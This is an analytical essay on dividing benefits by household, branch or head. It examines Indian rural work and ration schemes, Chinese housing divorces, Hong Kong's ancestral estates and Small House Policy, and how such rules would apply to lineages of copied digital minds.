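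Few families would see that difference in practice. In Tamil Nadu, about 5.4 million households had received work under the old scheme by mid-January 2026, with two and a half months of the financial year left. Only 9,600 of them, fewer than one in 500, had completed 100 days, and the average household had worked about 25. A year earlier the average was 47 days, and 118,000 households, under 2%, had reached the limit. Almost no one had a reason to divide a household just to get past 100 days. Some families may still have split to get a larger share of the rationed work, but they would have gained only a few weeks' wages.

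### Whom the defences shut out

Officials can check dates, names and family relationships but not motives, so every defence against splitting excludes some people who were not cheating.

Look-back rules are hardest on people whose marriages have really ended. Under Beijing's 2021 rule, a woman who left a marriage in which the couple had owned two homes could not buy one for three years, even if her husband had kept both. Shanghai's approval system could have been more lenient, but it left the decision to officials. The couples these rules targeted had it easier, because they could remarry, as Wu did. A shorter period would have been less harsh on people who had really separated, but also easier to wait out for couples who had divorced only on paper.

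A fixed register, like the frozen landholdings of Chinese villages, is more effective at stopping households from splitting, but it also leaves out children born later and women who marry in. It works even less well for a scheme meant to relieve hardship, because families can fall into hardship after the register is fixed.

Officials can also write a definition of the family and apply it to everyone. If the unit is everyone who eats from one kitchen, people who share a home to save money or provide care lose out. A widow who lives with her son's family has no claim of her own, though she would if she lived alone. The definition also rewards families for moving apart, or for telling an official that they have. Checks for duplicate ration cards do not prevent this, because the two cards list different names.

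Counting nuclear families removes much of that reward, since married brothers qualify separately even if they share a house. It is more generous to joint families and could cost more. It also shifts disputes to who counts as a dependant. Under the Indian guidelines, an elderly mother supported by her son would share his card, while Roy thought that needy adult sons and daughters should get their own cards. A family that wants another card then has to claim that a grown daughter supports herself, which is hard to disprove if she does a little paid work.

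As a narrower defence, Chinese cities could have recounted a couple's homes when they remarried and made them sell any above the limit. This would have caught Xu, who remarried the day after she got her third title, without affecting anyone who stayed divorced. But it would have forced people to sell homes they had bought lawfully, and couples could have avoided it by never remarrying. China Daily reported that quite a lot of divorced couples were still living together.

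## Lineage estates and house-building rights in Hong Kong

In Hong Kong's mostly rural New Territories, many village families have some benefits divided by branch and others by head. Their ancestral land belongs jointly to the founder's living male descendants, and by custom the line of each of his sons gets an equal share of the rent from this fixed estate. The government also lets every eligible man build one house in his lifetime, however many brothers he has, and the total number of houses isn't fixed.

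### Land held in an ancestor's name

The Legislative Council's research briefing *Tso and Tong in the New Territories* (2022) traces these estates back about a thousand years. A *tso* usually begins when a man dies and his family sets aside some or all of his land in his name, never to be sold or divided. A living man can found a family *tong* for the same purpose, and the *tong* may also pay for schooling and welfare.

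Membership normally passes only through men. A male member has an interest in the land from birth until death, so he has no share to leave to his sons, who already have their own. This prevents the fractionation that ruined many American Indian allotments, because a death removes an owner instead of creating several new ones. The Man Wing Sau Tso, which is 400 to 500 years old, had about 600 members in 2018.

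### A three-branch estate

Suppose a tso has HK$900,000 of rent left each year after paying for its rites and upkeep. The founder had three sons, whose branches (*fong*) now have 5, 20 and 75 living male members. By custom each branch gets a third, much as under strict per stirpes, though estates can make their own rules. The table assumes that each branch then divides its third equally among its members.

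| Branch | Living male members | Branch total, by branch | Each member, by branch | Branch total, by head | Each member, by head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son's | 5 | HK$300,000 | HK$60,000 | HK$45,000 | HK$9,000 |
| Middle son's | 20 | HK$300,000 | HK$15,000 | HK$180,000 | HK$9,000 |
| Youngest son's | 75 | HK$300,000 | HK$4,000 | HK$675,000 | HK$9,000 |

A man in the smallest branch gets fifteen times as much as a man in the largest. If another boy is born in the largest branch, its members' shares fall to about HK$3,947 and nobody else loses anything. If the estate divided its income by head, the same birth would reduce the share of each of the 100 existing members to about HK$8,911.

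A household can still gain from having sons, but the extra money comes only from the rest of its own branch. In the youngest son's line, a father with one son collects two shares, or HK$8,000 a year. A second son raises that to about HK$11,842. A tso counts boys while their father is still alive, unlike American inheritance law.

The branch might instead keep dividing by line of descent. If the youngest son had two sons, whose lines now have 15 and 60 members, each line would receive HK$150,000. Each member would get HK$10,000 in the smaller line and HK$2,500 in the larger.

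The usual argument for dividing by branch is that descendants take their ancestor's place. This is persuasive for the founder's grandchildren, but after four centuries the rule leaves some men better off because their distant ancestors had few sons.

### Managers and consent to sell

A tso is not a legal entity, so it deals with its land through a manager and must register him with the government. The New Territories Ordinance lets him act as if he were the sole owner, provided he gives notice and an official consents. Members generally choose him by consensus. In some estates each branch picks its own manager, and the post may rotate within the branch. One tong with three branches resolved to have six managers, two from each. In the example above, that arrangement would give the branch of 5 men as many managers as the branch of 75.

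Managers usually serve for life, and some have died or moved abroad without being replaced. In September 2021 the government was holding about HK$760 million in compensation for land it had taken from 70 tso and tong. Of these, 49 had no manager, and members of the other 21 objected to the manager receiving the money.

Selling land voluntarily is harder. Custom permits a sale only out of necessity, such as hardship among the descendants, and only if every member agrees. The Ordinance does not mention unanimity, but the government requires it based on court rulings. A 1986 High Court judgment allowed for different local customs. Experts in that case cited early twentieth-century Chinese rulings that had accepted the joint consent of the branch heads, or a majority vote at a meeting the heads had called. If the branch heads' consent were enough, a sale in the example would need the approval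 of three men instead of 100.

Unanimous consent is hard to get in a large estate. If each of 600 members independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance of all agreeing would be 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about one in 400. Relatives don't decide independently, though, and officials apply the rule leniently. They post a notice of the sale in the village and can approve it if nobody objects, so silence in effect counts as consent. According to a news report that the Legislative Council cites, the government approved 378 of 461 applications (82%) from 2015 to 2020. Those figures leave out sales that managers never proposed because they knew someone would object.

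### Who belongs

Officials do not keep up-to-date membership lists for these estates. When a tso applies to register a manager, the District Office may ask for a full list to check that most members support him. Compiling one can require tracing men whose families emigrated generations ago.

Lowering the threshold for a sale would not remove this problem. *Freeing up Hong Kong's ancestral lands for development*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, points out that a rule of 80% consent would still require someone to identify all the descendants. An official can't tell whether 480 signatures are enough without knowing whether the tso has 600 members or 700.

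A false claimant to the rent takes money only from his supposed branch, but he could block a sale by the whole estate. Adoption can matter more, because it can change how much the other branches receive. Chinese custom let a man without sons adopt one, often a nephew, to continue his line. If the eldest son's branch in the example died out, the other two would each receive HK$450,000 instead of HK$300,000, so they would have good reason to challenge an adoption that kept it going.

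### One house for each man

The right to build has existed since December 1972. According to the Development Bureau's *LCQ3*, a July 2025 reply to a legislator, an applicant must be a man aged 18 or over who is descended through the male line from someone who lived in a recognised New Territories village in 1898. He may apply once in his lifetime to build a house in his own village. The house can have up to three storeys and cover up to 65.03 square metres, which allows about 195 square metres of floor space.

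A man who already owns a suitable plot pays no land premium, the fee Hong Kong's government normally charges for permission to put land to a more valuable use. He may also exchange his plot for another, or buy a government site at a discounted price, which in 1996 was two-thirds of the market value.

The 1898 date limits which families qualify but not how many of their descendants do. If a village starts with 40 eligible men and every man has one son, each generation still has only 40 men but can claim 40 more houses, because nobody gives a house back when its builder dies. After five generations the village would have 200 houses. If every man had two sons, it would have 40 + 80 + 160 + 320 + 640, or 1,240.

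Nobody has a reliable count of the men who could claim. The usual figure is about 240,000, which the Heung Yee Kuk, the statutory body that represents the villagers, estimated some two decades ago. If each of them built a house of the maximum size, the houses would cover about 1,560 hectares, not counting paths or drains. According to official figures from around 2012, village zones had roughly 900 to 1,200 hectares of unallocated government land, some of it on slopes or in gaps between houses. The comparison is rough, since many men would build on private land and some would never apply.

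According to a legislator's question in the Development Bureau's *LCQ9*, 10,513 applications were pending at the end of 2024. The government approved just over 800 that year. At that rate, clearing the queue would take about 13 years even if nobody else applied, and approving one application for each of the 240,000 men would take about 300 years.

Officials say they now process more than 2,500 applications a year, but that total includes refusals and cases they have classed as complicated and set aside for more work. Applicants also cause some of the delay. According to a progress report from the Tai Po District Lands Office, 490 approved applications in that district were waiting for the applicant to sign or reply at the end of March 2026. Completed grants there fell to 60 in the year to that date, from 169 the year before.

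In 2016 the development secretary, Paul Chan, said he preferred to delay reviewing the policy and let time take its course, as the South China Morning Post's *Low priority* (2016) reported. Delay alone is unlikely to settle the matter, because more men turn 18 every year.

### Selling the right to build

A villager without land or savings can still profit from his right if a developer will pay for it. Typically the developer buys farmland, divides it into plots and puts each one in a villager's name. The villager applies to build as the owner, without disclosing his agreement with the developer, and receives a fee. Once the house is finished, he applies to lift the restriction on selling it, and the developer pays the premium. A buyer with no connection to the village can then move in.

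A villager may lawfully sell a finished house if he meets the conditions of his grant. The offence is deceiving the Lands Department about who owns the plot or about a deal made beforehand. In December 2015 a court convicted a developer and 11 villagers of conspiracy to defraud and sent them to prison. Such cases are hard to prove, because the agreement is private and both sides profit from it.

Chan (2026) reports in *政府披露丁屋政策最新數據* that by the end of June 2026 the government had issued 41,453 completion certificates for small houses and approved 15,612 requests to lift resale restrictions. That is about 38 approvals for every 100 completed houses, but this ratio is a poor guide to how many men sold their rights in advance. Some owners will have built a house for themselves and decided to sell years later. Other houses can be sold without approval because some restrictions lapse after a few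 years.

### The challenge in court

Kwok Cheuk-kin, a retired civil servant, asked the courts to strike down the policy as discriminatory. According to the law firm Boase Cohen & Collins, the government and the Heung Yee Kuk admitted that it discriminates. But they defended it under Article 40 of the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution, which protects the "lawful traditional rights and interests" of the New Territories' indigenous inhabitants. "Indigenous" here means descended from the villagers of 1898.

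In April 2019 the Court of First Instance partly agreed with Kwok. It accepted that free licences to build on one's own land continued a practice from before 1898, but found no such history for land exchanges or discounted government sites. All the parties appealed. The Court of Appeal upheld the whole policy in January 2021, and the Court of Final Appeal did the same that November in *Kwok Cheuk Kin v. Director of Lands and Others* (2021).

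The final judgment depended on what Article 40 meant when China adopted the Basic Law in 1990. By then the policy was 18 years old, and critics had called for its abolition while the Basic Law was being prepared. The judges wrote that Article 40 "marked the rejection of these demands", as quoted by the South China Morning Post. On this reading, the villagers did not have to trace each kind of grant back to 1898. An objector also could not defeat the right by showing that it favours men of a certain descent, because Article 40 had protected the right with that preference included. The ruling settles only whether the policy is constitutional, not whether it is a fair or sensible way to distribute land.

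### Promises, daughters and newcomers

In 1898, the British governor promised to protect the villagers' land interests and respect their "good customs". The colonial government then declared all the land Crown property and turned the villagers from freeholders into leaseholders. Villagers can therefore argue that the right to build is part of what they are owed for accepting British rule. This argument is stronger for a house on a family's own plot than for a discounted site on public land, and the judge made roughly that distinction in 2019.

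Ancestral estates have a different defence. They fund rites and hold the lineage together, and each member has only a lifetime interest in the land, which is also meant to support his descendants. If a majority could sell the land, living members could spend what later male descendants were meant to live on. Requiring everyone's consent makes that less likely, though it can't prevent a sale if all living members agree.

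Neither institution gives daughters an equal place. A 1994 reform allowed women to inherit ordinary rural land but did not cover tso and tong land, and Hong Kong's law against sex discrimination exempts the Small House Policy. The land-lease law has also favoured male heirs. Under *New Territories Leases (Extension)* (1988), special terms for villagers' rural holdings end if the whole property goes to someone outside the male line.

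Including women would affect the estate and the right to build very differently. If the three-branch estate admitted as many women as it has men, each member's share would halve, but the branches would still get HK$300,000 each and nobody outside the lineage would pay anything. Extending the right to build to women would roughly double the number of claimants, and the extra houses would need land. If daughters could also pass the right to their children, the number of claimants would keep growing faster than it does now.

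Critics also object that both institutions tie up land in a crowded city. In the 1980s, the ancestral estates held an estimated 2,400 to 2,790 hectares. By comparison, in 2021 the government expected about 600 hectares of additional development land in the Northern Metropolis, its planned urban area near the mainland border, to provide up to 186,000 homes and space for businesses. The estates have lost some land since the 1980s, and much of the rest may be unsuitable for building, so their holdings can't be converted into homes at the same rate. Small houses use land inefficiently because they are limited to three storeys.

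The objection to privilege by descent applies mainly to the right to build, because the Small House Policy distributes building permission and sometimes public land, while a tso shares out income from land that a family set aside for its own descendants. Under the policy, a man whose ancestors moved to the village in 1899 cannot apply, even if his family has lived there ever since.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

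Some supporters of the villagers want to let them pool their rights and build apartment blocks. Thirty small houses of the maximum size cover about 1,950 square metres, while a 15-storey block with the same floor space would cover about 390. The Development Bureau rejected the idea in July 2025, arguing that the policy exists to let villagers live in low-density villages and that the controversy would distract officials from the Northern Metropolis. Pooling would have used less land per claimant, but each generation would still have brought new claims.

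The bureau also said it had no plans to review the policy, and the government repeated in October 2026 that it planned no full review. The government's changes have been administrative. In January 2025 it began a trial that lets owners in Yuen Long hire professionals to certify that a finished house meets the rules, and it extended the trial to the North District that July. The trial shortens the wait for a completion certificate but not for permission to build.

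In June 2026 the government announced a pilot scheme that lets residents of two villages in Sheung Shui turn their entire houses into shops, restaurants or guest houses without applying, as Cheng (2026) reports in *Scheme allows residents in 2 villages to turn houses fully into tourist sites*. This makes houses more valuable to people who already have them, but it doesn't change who may build one.

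The ancestral estates appear to have seen no comparable change in these two years, and the requirement of unanimous consent still appears to be in force. In 2021 the government promised to review how the estates are managed and consider amending the Ordinance. The Heung Yee Kuk itself had proposed a lower threshold for sales, or exchanges of land when the government needed a site, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong rural leaders seek changes in the law*. Others have suggested replacing tso and tong with modern corporations. Earlier, a working group had drawn up model internal rules and relied on persuasion to get the estates to adopt them, but some members were reluctant to adopt written rules at all.

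## The rules applied to lineages of copied minds

Shulman and Bostrom suggest three ways to stop copiers from gaining money or votes. They reach all three by asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans who could multiply as easily as copied minds can. Parents in such a society might have to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or obtain one of a limited number of permits to reproduce. Anyone who duplicated themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates.

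### Bonds, quotas and shared votes

The earlier example of ten lineages shows what each remedy would do. Each lineage begins with one mind and receives 100 units of a yearly fund of 1,000, and one lineage then makes 90 copies of its only member. Suppose that running a mind costs two units a year and that savings earn 4% a year. A bond to keep one copy running indefinitely would cost 50 units, so bonds for all 90 would cost 4,500 units, or 45 years of the lineage's original income.

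Few lineages could afford that, but a rich one could still profit if its copies also drew on the fund. The interest on the bonds would pay for the copies' upkeep, and division by head would raise the lineage's income by 810 units a year, so it would recover the 4,500 units in less than six years. A bond therefore removes the incentive to copy only if the copies it supports have no claim on the fund. The government would also have to decide what happens to the money when a copy stops running, because if the copier got it back, they would receive 50 units for deleting a copy.

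A quota limits the total number of copies but not who makes them. Suppose the government issues ten permits and divides the fund by head. If each lineage uses one permit, every mind gets 50 units and every lineage still gets 100. If one lineage buys all ten, it has 11 of the 20 minds and gets 550 units. To prevent this, the government would need to set a limit for each lineage or give each one a permit that it could not sell.

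Sharing votes keeps a lineage at one vote in total, but each member's share depends on the procedure. If an original makes 90 copies at once and shares its vote equally, each instance gets 1/91 of a vote. If it makes them one at a time and gives each new copy half of what it has left, the first copy gets half a vote, the second gets a quarter, and the original ends up with almost nothing. A commenter in *Ideas wanted*, a discussion of democracy among copied minds on the forum LessWrong, proposes dividing a copier's voting power in this way. Another commenter would give copies votes only after they have had time to diverge from the original, but a copier could get around this rule by waiting.

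Sharing an income is harsher than sharing a vote. Ninety-one instances with the same opinion still cast one full vote for it, and having a small fraction of a vote physically harms nobody. But 1/91 of an income may not be enough to keep any of them running. Another commenter in the same discussion raises this objection about guaranteed minimum incomes.

Imagining human duplicates doesn't fully settle the matter. Most people would probably agree that a woman who duplicated herself should pay for her duplicate, but far fewer would let the duplicate starve if she could not pay. But the duplicate would remember deciding to go ahead, so in some sense it would have accepted the terms, which a newborn child has not. Bostrom and Shulman give a reason not to rely on this acceptance. Someone could engineer a mind to consent, or an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited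 underclass. The minds most willing to accept poverty for their copies would then make the most copies.

Recent writers have mostly discussed whether digital minds should have legal standing. In *Should AIs be people too?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) gives mass copying as one reason to refuse AI systems legal personhood, because "one person, one vote" assumes that nobody can mass-produce persons. Refusal would stop anyone from copying minds to gain votes, but so would sharing votes within a lineage, so his case has to rest mainly on his other arguments, about human control and responsibility. Brakel also distinguishes the limited personhood of companies, which can own property and sign contracts, from that of citizens, who can vote, and copying threatens elections only if digital minds get the kind that citizens have.

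Ownership creates another problem that vote-sharing would not solve. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that letting companies vote would give extra votes to the people who run them. Similarly, someone who controlled five lineages would control five votes, even if no lineage had made a copy.

### Hanson's clans

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) forecast a society of *ems*, computer emulations of particular human brains. He expects this society to treat groups of copies as units for many purposes. He calls all the ems copied from one human a clan, which is close to what a lineage means here. He expects clan members to trust one another more than identical twins do, and he therefore expects clans rather than individuals to borrow money, answer for harm and negotiate wages.

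Hanson thinks that giving every em one vote would work badly, and that weighting votes by running speed might be feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. He estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so one em at a thousand times human speed costs about as much as a thousand at human speed. Under speed weighting, it would also have as many votes as they do together. Copying would bring no advantage over speeding up, but anyone who could afford more hardware could get more votes either way.

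The blog post *Em Redistribution* predicts that each clan would mostly deal with its own internal inequality, partly because clans have no natural smaller units to compare. It also predicts that governments would compare clans by their members' average income. Governments would be unlikely to even out clans' total wealth, since governments today almost never take from families with many descendants to give to families with few.

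In this society, most members of the largest clans earn barely enough to run, so they count as poor when individual incomes are compared, even though their clans are rich. Transfers from richer to poorer individuals would therefore take from the descendants of less successful humans and give to the descendants of the most successful ones.

A lineage share would prevent that, but it could be far too severe. In *The Future of Inequality*, Hanson imagines trillions of ems, most of them from a few hundred clans. Suppose a trillion ems belong to 500 equal-sized clans, and eight billion humans each count as a group of one. If every group gets the same amount, all the ems together receive about one sixteen-millionth of the fund, and each em gets one two-billionth of what a human gets.

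This was a forecast, not a recommendation, and it assumed that emulations would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. Other kinds of AI have instead advanced first, so clans of emulated humans may never exist. Comparing a few enormous groups with billions of tiny ones would be just as difficult with any other kind of mind that people can copy.

### Claims on behalf of future copies

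A lineage might try to claim money for copies it has not yet made. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan (2015) describe six people sharing a pie. A first slice, one sixth of the pie, gives each of them 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice adds half as much as the one before. One of them announces that doctors will split her into a hundred people next week. She argues that she is already a hundred people and should have the whole pie.

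Her argument relies on a theory of personal identity that the philosopher David Lewis and others have defended. If one person becomes two, the theory holds, there were two people all along, who shared a body until they separated. The story adds two ethical assumptions: we should produce as much wellbeing as possible, and we should measure it by adding up how well each person fares. The other five people lose 160 units by giving up their slices. Eating the whole pie gives one person 63 units instead of 32, a gain of only 31, but for a hundred people the gain is 3,100. Average enjoyment also rises, from 32 to 60. (The paper gives other figures for the averages, with the same result.)

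Briggs and Nolan consider this unfair and absurd, so they look for an assumption to give up. They think it more promising to measure the wellbeing of *person-stages*, the parts of a person's life that exist at particular times. Only six person-stages are around the table, so her enjoyment counts once. A public fund that followed this approach would pay nothing for planned copies. But after the split, a hundred separate person-stages would exist at any one time and each would count, so the proposal gives no reason to refuse copies that already exist.

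In a second case from the same paper, a machine splits a dying patient into two people, each slightly more than half as well off as the patient would have been. Anyone who wants the greatest total wellbeing should approve of this split and of splitting the two again, even though each resulting person is worse off than the undivided patient would have been. A fixed lineage share might not discourage minds that reason this way from copying themselves, even as their copies grew poorer.

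### Splitting and the square root

Dividing by lineage gives a lineage a reason to split. If the lineage of 91 registers as ten lineages, there are 19 groups, and it collects 10/19 of the fund, or 526 units. If every instance registers separately, the lineage collects 910 units, the same as under division by head.

A compromise would let a lineage's share grow more slowly than its membership. Statisticians who compare living standards often divide a household's income by the square root of its size, which assumes that four people living together need only twice as much as one person alone. If the fund is divided in proportion to the square root of each lineage's size, the lineage of 91 has a weight of 9.54 and the other nine have a weight of 1 each. The large lineage gets 9.54/18.54 of the fund, or about 515 units. In the table, "registered as ten" means that the large lineage is registered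 as nine groups of nine instances and one of ten.

| Rule | Lineage of 91 | Each of its instances | Each other lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage share | 100 | 1.1 | 100 |
| Lineage share, registered as ten | 526 | 5.8 | 52.6 |
| Square root | 515 | 5.7 | 53.9 |
| Square root, registered as ten | 770 | 8.5 | 25.5 |
| By head | 910 | 10 | 10 |

Weighting a group by the square root of its size reduces the inequality between instances, but it rewards both copying and splitting. No formula based only on group size can avoid both. Let w(n) be the weight of a group of n. A single mind gains nothing by copying itself only if w(2) is no larger than w(1). A pair gains nothing by splitting only if w(2) is at least 2w(1), the combined weight of two groups of one. Both conditions can hold only if w(1) is zero, in which case a mind on its own gets nothing.

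A government can keep a lineage from gaining shares by splitting if it records where each share came from. The parts of the lineage then divide the old share instead of each receiving a new one, as Chinese households do when they split and their farmland allotment is frozen. Voting power can be divided the same way. The method needs a reliable record of which minds descend from which and a separate rule for admitting minds that are not copies of anyone.

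### Inheritance rules for minds that don't die

If the fund were an estate and the ten originals were the owner's children, the original in the large lineage would inherit 100 units and its 90 copies would inherit nothing, because under the inheritance rules a living ancestor blocks its descendants. Human families can tolerate this because parents usually support their children and eventually die. An original mind may never stop running, so its copies might never inherit.

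If the original did stop, strict per stirpes would pass its 100 units to the 90 copies, at about 1.1 units each. Pooling by generation would bring back headcount inflation. If all ten originals stopped, leaving 90 copies in the large lineage and one in each of the others, the 99 copies would share the fund equally. The large lineage would get about 909 units and each of the others about 10.

Pooling would also reward an original for stopping at the right moment. Suppose one other original has already stopped and left a single copy, which receives 100 units. If the original in the large lineage now stops too, the two shares form a pool for 91 copies. The large lineage gets 198 units instead of 100, and the other lineage's copy gets 2.2. This resembles an heir disclaiming an inheritance to help his children, except that the original could pause itself and restart later, so it need not give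 anything up permanently. The law would therefore have to specify whether a paused mind counts as dead.

### Where families and lineages differ

Cheap copying removes the main limits on how fast a family can grow, so the behaviour of couples in Meitan after the land freeze is weak evidence of how a mind that can copy itself in seconds would behave. False names on headright lists and ration cards are a closer parallel, because adding one takes almost no money or effort.

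When copying is fast, the timing of the count also matters. A lineage could make 90 copies for the day of the count and delete them the next morning, and division by head would give it 910 units for the year. If the government instead counted the average number of instances running over the year, those copies would add only 90/365, or about a quarter of a mind, and the lineage would get 122 units. Averaging would not deter a lineage that kept its copies running, but it would deal sensibly with the short-lived workers that Hanson expects to do most of the work in the society he describes. These copies begin in the morning and end or retire by the close of the working day, so a single count would include them all if taken at midday but might miss them at midnight.

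Waiting periods are harder to set for minds that run at different speeds. Some Chinese cities used a three-year look-back period for divorced home buyers. For a mind running a thousand times faster than a human, that period would last 3,000 subjective years.

Children have two parents, so marriages between large and small branches mix their inheritances over time. An exact copy has only one parent, which makes the register simpler because each instance belongs to a single line of descent. But nothing evens out the shares, because the lineage of 91 and a lineage of one cannot mix through marriage.

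Households save money by sharing a kitchen and a roof, which is why the square-root scale makes sense for them. If each instance needs its own hardware, 91 instances cost about 91 times as much as one. Other designs might save far more than a family does, for example by letting many instances share one stored set of parameters. Until these costs are known, a scale borrowed from human households would be arbitrary.

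Digital minds can also economise by running more slowly, which people cannot do. If running one instance at full speed costs two units and the cost falls in proportion to speed, a lineage share of 100 units could keep all 91 instances running at about 55% of full speed. They would think and work more slowly and probably earn less, but none would have to stop.

An owner might also copy a mind against its will. According to a reply to Hanson on Econlib (2016), humans would at first control which brains they copied and what conditions the copies woke up in, and most emulated minds would effectively be slaves. Under division by head, an owner who kept the copies' payments would profit from each copy, as Virginia's planters profited from the headrights for their servants.

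Giving each lineage one share removes the profit from making copies, but it lets a copier hurt the person copied. A thief who stole someone's mind and ran 90 copies of it would cut the victim's income from 100 units to 1.1, and a rival might do so out of malice. Bostrom and Shulman compare stealing digital minds to kidnapping and human trafficking. It would be fairer to make whoever created the copies pay for them, if officials could find that person. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* would go further and transfer the culprit's property and rights to the copy.

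Unlike an estate, an income paid every year needs either repeated counts or frozen shares. Each new count gives a lineage another chance to increase its share by adding copies. Freezing the shares prevents this but lets inequality grow much faster than it did among Guizhou's farming families. If a lineage doubles every year on a frozen share, each instance has less than a thousandth of the original income after ten years. A new mind that is not a copy of anyone would receive nothing unless the government kept a reserve for newcomers.

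### Who speaks for a lineage

A government that pays lineages has to know who may collect the money. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances may have collective rights and responsibilities, because they can resemble one another more than a person resembles her self of decades earlier. Fresh copies would probably agree on a representative more easily than the hundreds of cousins who share a Hong Kong estate. But their experiences would soon differ, and they might quarrel over the money. In the lineage of 91, if all the other instances stopped running, the remaining one could collect 100 units instead of 1.1.

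If the original manages the lineage's share, it can keep everything for itself. If the instances decide by majority vote, they can gain votes by copying themselves. Suppose a lineage has ten instances and one of them makes nine copies of itself. That instance and its copies then have 10 of the 19 votes and can outvote the rest. To prevent this, an instance that copies itself would have to split its own vote with its copies, so that voting power is shared by branch within the lineage too.

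A guaranteed minimum would protect each instance more directly, but someone has to pay for it. If the minimum is two units, 91 instances need 182, while the lineage share provides 100. If the fund supplies the other 82, every copy after the fiftieth brings the lineage another two units at the other lineages' expense. If the copier has to post a bond beforehand, the other lineages pay nothing, but the guarantee doesn't protect copies made illegally without a bond.

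An instance could also have a right to leave with its own part of the share, which would let it escape a manager who paid it nothing. The lineage's total would not rise, but the instance would leave with only 1.1 units. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a right to leave certain conditions permanently, backed by a ban on reloading saved copies that had objected to being reloaded. Without such a ban, a manager could delete an instance that refused and restart an earlier version that had not yet refused.

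Somebody would have to enforce these rights inside privately owned computers, where mistreatment is easy to hide. Bostrom and Shulman propose an equivalent of child protection services. They also point out that if a set of copies earns its living from a skill they all have, an instance that sells the skill could ruin the others, so some limit on such sales may be necessary.

### Fair-share scheduling

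Computer engineers already divide a scarce resource among things that copy themselves. A *process* is a running program, and it can start further processes almost instantly. If a computer divides its time equally among processes, a user with nine processes gets nine times as much as a user with one. In *A Fair Share Scheduler* (1988), Judy Kay and Piers Lauder described a system that gave shares of the machine to users instead of processes. It recorded how much each user had consumed, with recent use counting most, and lowered the priority of anyone who had exceeded their share.

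If two users have equal shares, and one has nine busy processes while the other has one, each user gets half the machine's time. Each of the nine processes gets about 5.6%. Starting a tenth process slows the user's other nine and doesn't affect anyone else. Kay and Lauder also wanted every process to receive some time, so that none would wait indefinitely.

Carl Waldspurger and William Weihl reached a similar result by another method in *Lottery Scheduling* (1994). The computer draws a ticket for each short slice of time, and a process with 20 of the 100 tickets wins about a fifth of the draws. Users can issue tickets to their own processes in a private currency, backed by a fixed number of the system's tickets. If a user issues twice as many, each is worth half as much, and other users' chances stay the same. A user can also give an important process more tickets than a trivial one, as a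 lineage might give more money to some instances than to others.

Such methods are now routine. The Linux operating system lets administrators put processes into groups and give each group a weight, and many supercomputing centres use a program called Slurm, which can take past use into account when ordering jobs. Groups can also contain smaller groups. A university department may have a fixed share that it divides among laboratories, which divide it among researchers. A laboratory's share stays the same if it registers extra researchers, so it takes nothing from other laboratories.

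Fair-share scheduling shows that a group share can work even when members multiply in milliseconds, but it operates under favourable conditions. Administrators create the accounts and usually know who is behind them, so one user can't easily claim several shares. An idle process needs no time, and the scheduler can give its share to others, whereas a mind with no income may have to stop running. Most importantly, users control their processes and may delete any of them. Nobody thinks deletion wrongs a process, so engineers have never had to protect members of a group from whoever controls it.

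### Equal status and uncertain descent

The moral objection to a lineage share is that an instance's interests do not shrink when someone copies it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines an AI called Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's, and argues that she has a similar interest in a say over the rules she lives under. A second Emma would have the same interest, as well as the sense of justice and the conception of a good life on which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar base political standing. Bostrom and Shulman allow unequal treatment on practical grounds, for example a limit on the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication. Their argument is fairly convincing for votes, because unlimited copying would let one lineage decide every election. It is weaker for the money an instance needs to keep running, because cutting a copy's income punishes it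 for what its maker did.

Deciding which minds share a lineage could be as hard as counting them. A reader commenting under *The Future of Inequality* argues that software would start and end conscious processes so rapidly, some of them inside others, that asking how many ems exist would make no sense. Even if minds were stable, grouping them by descent could give different results from grouping them by similarity. Two copies of one mind may have little in common after a century of different experiences, yet they share a lineage. A company could also train two nearly identical minds separately, so that neither was a copy of the other. A register based on descent would give them two shares, and the company could gain another share by training a third. A register based on similarity would stop this, but officials would then have to decide how different two minds must be to count as separate,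 and a lineage could alter its copies just enough to meet that standard.
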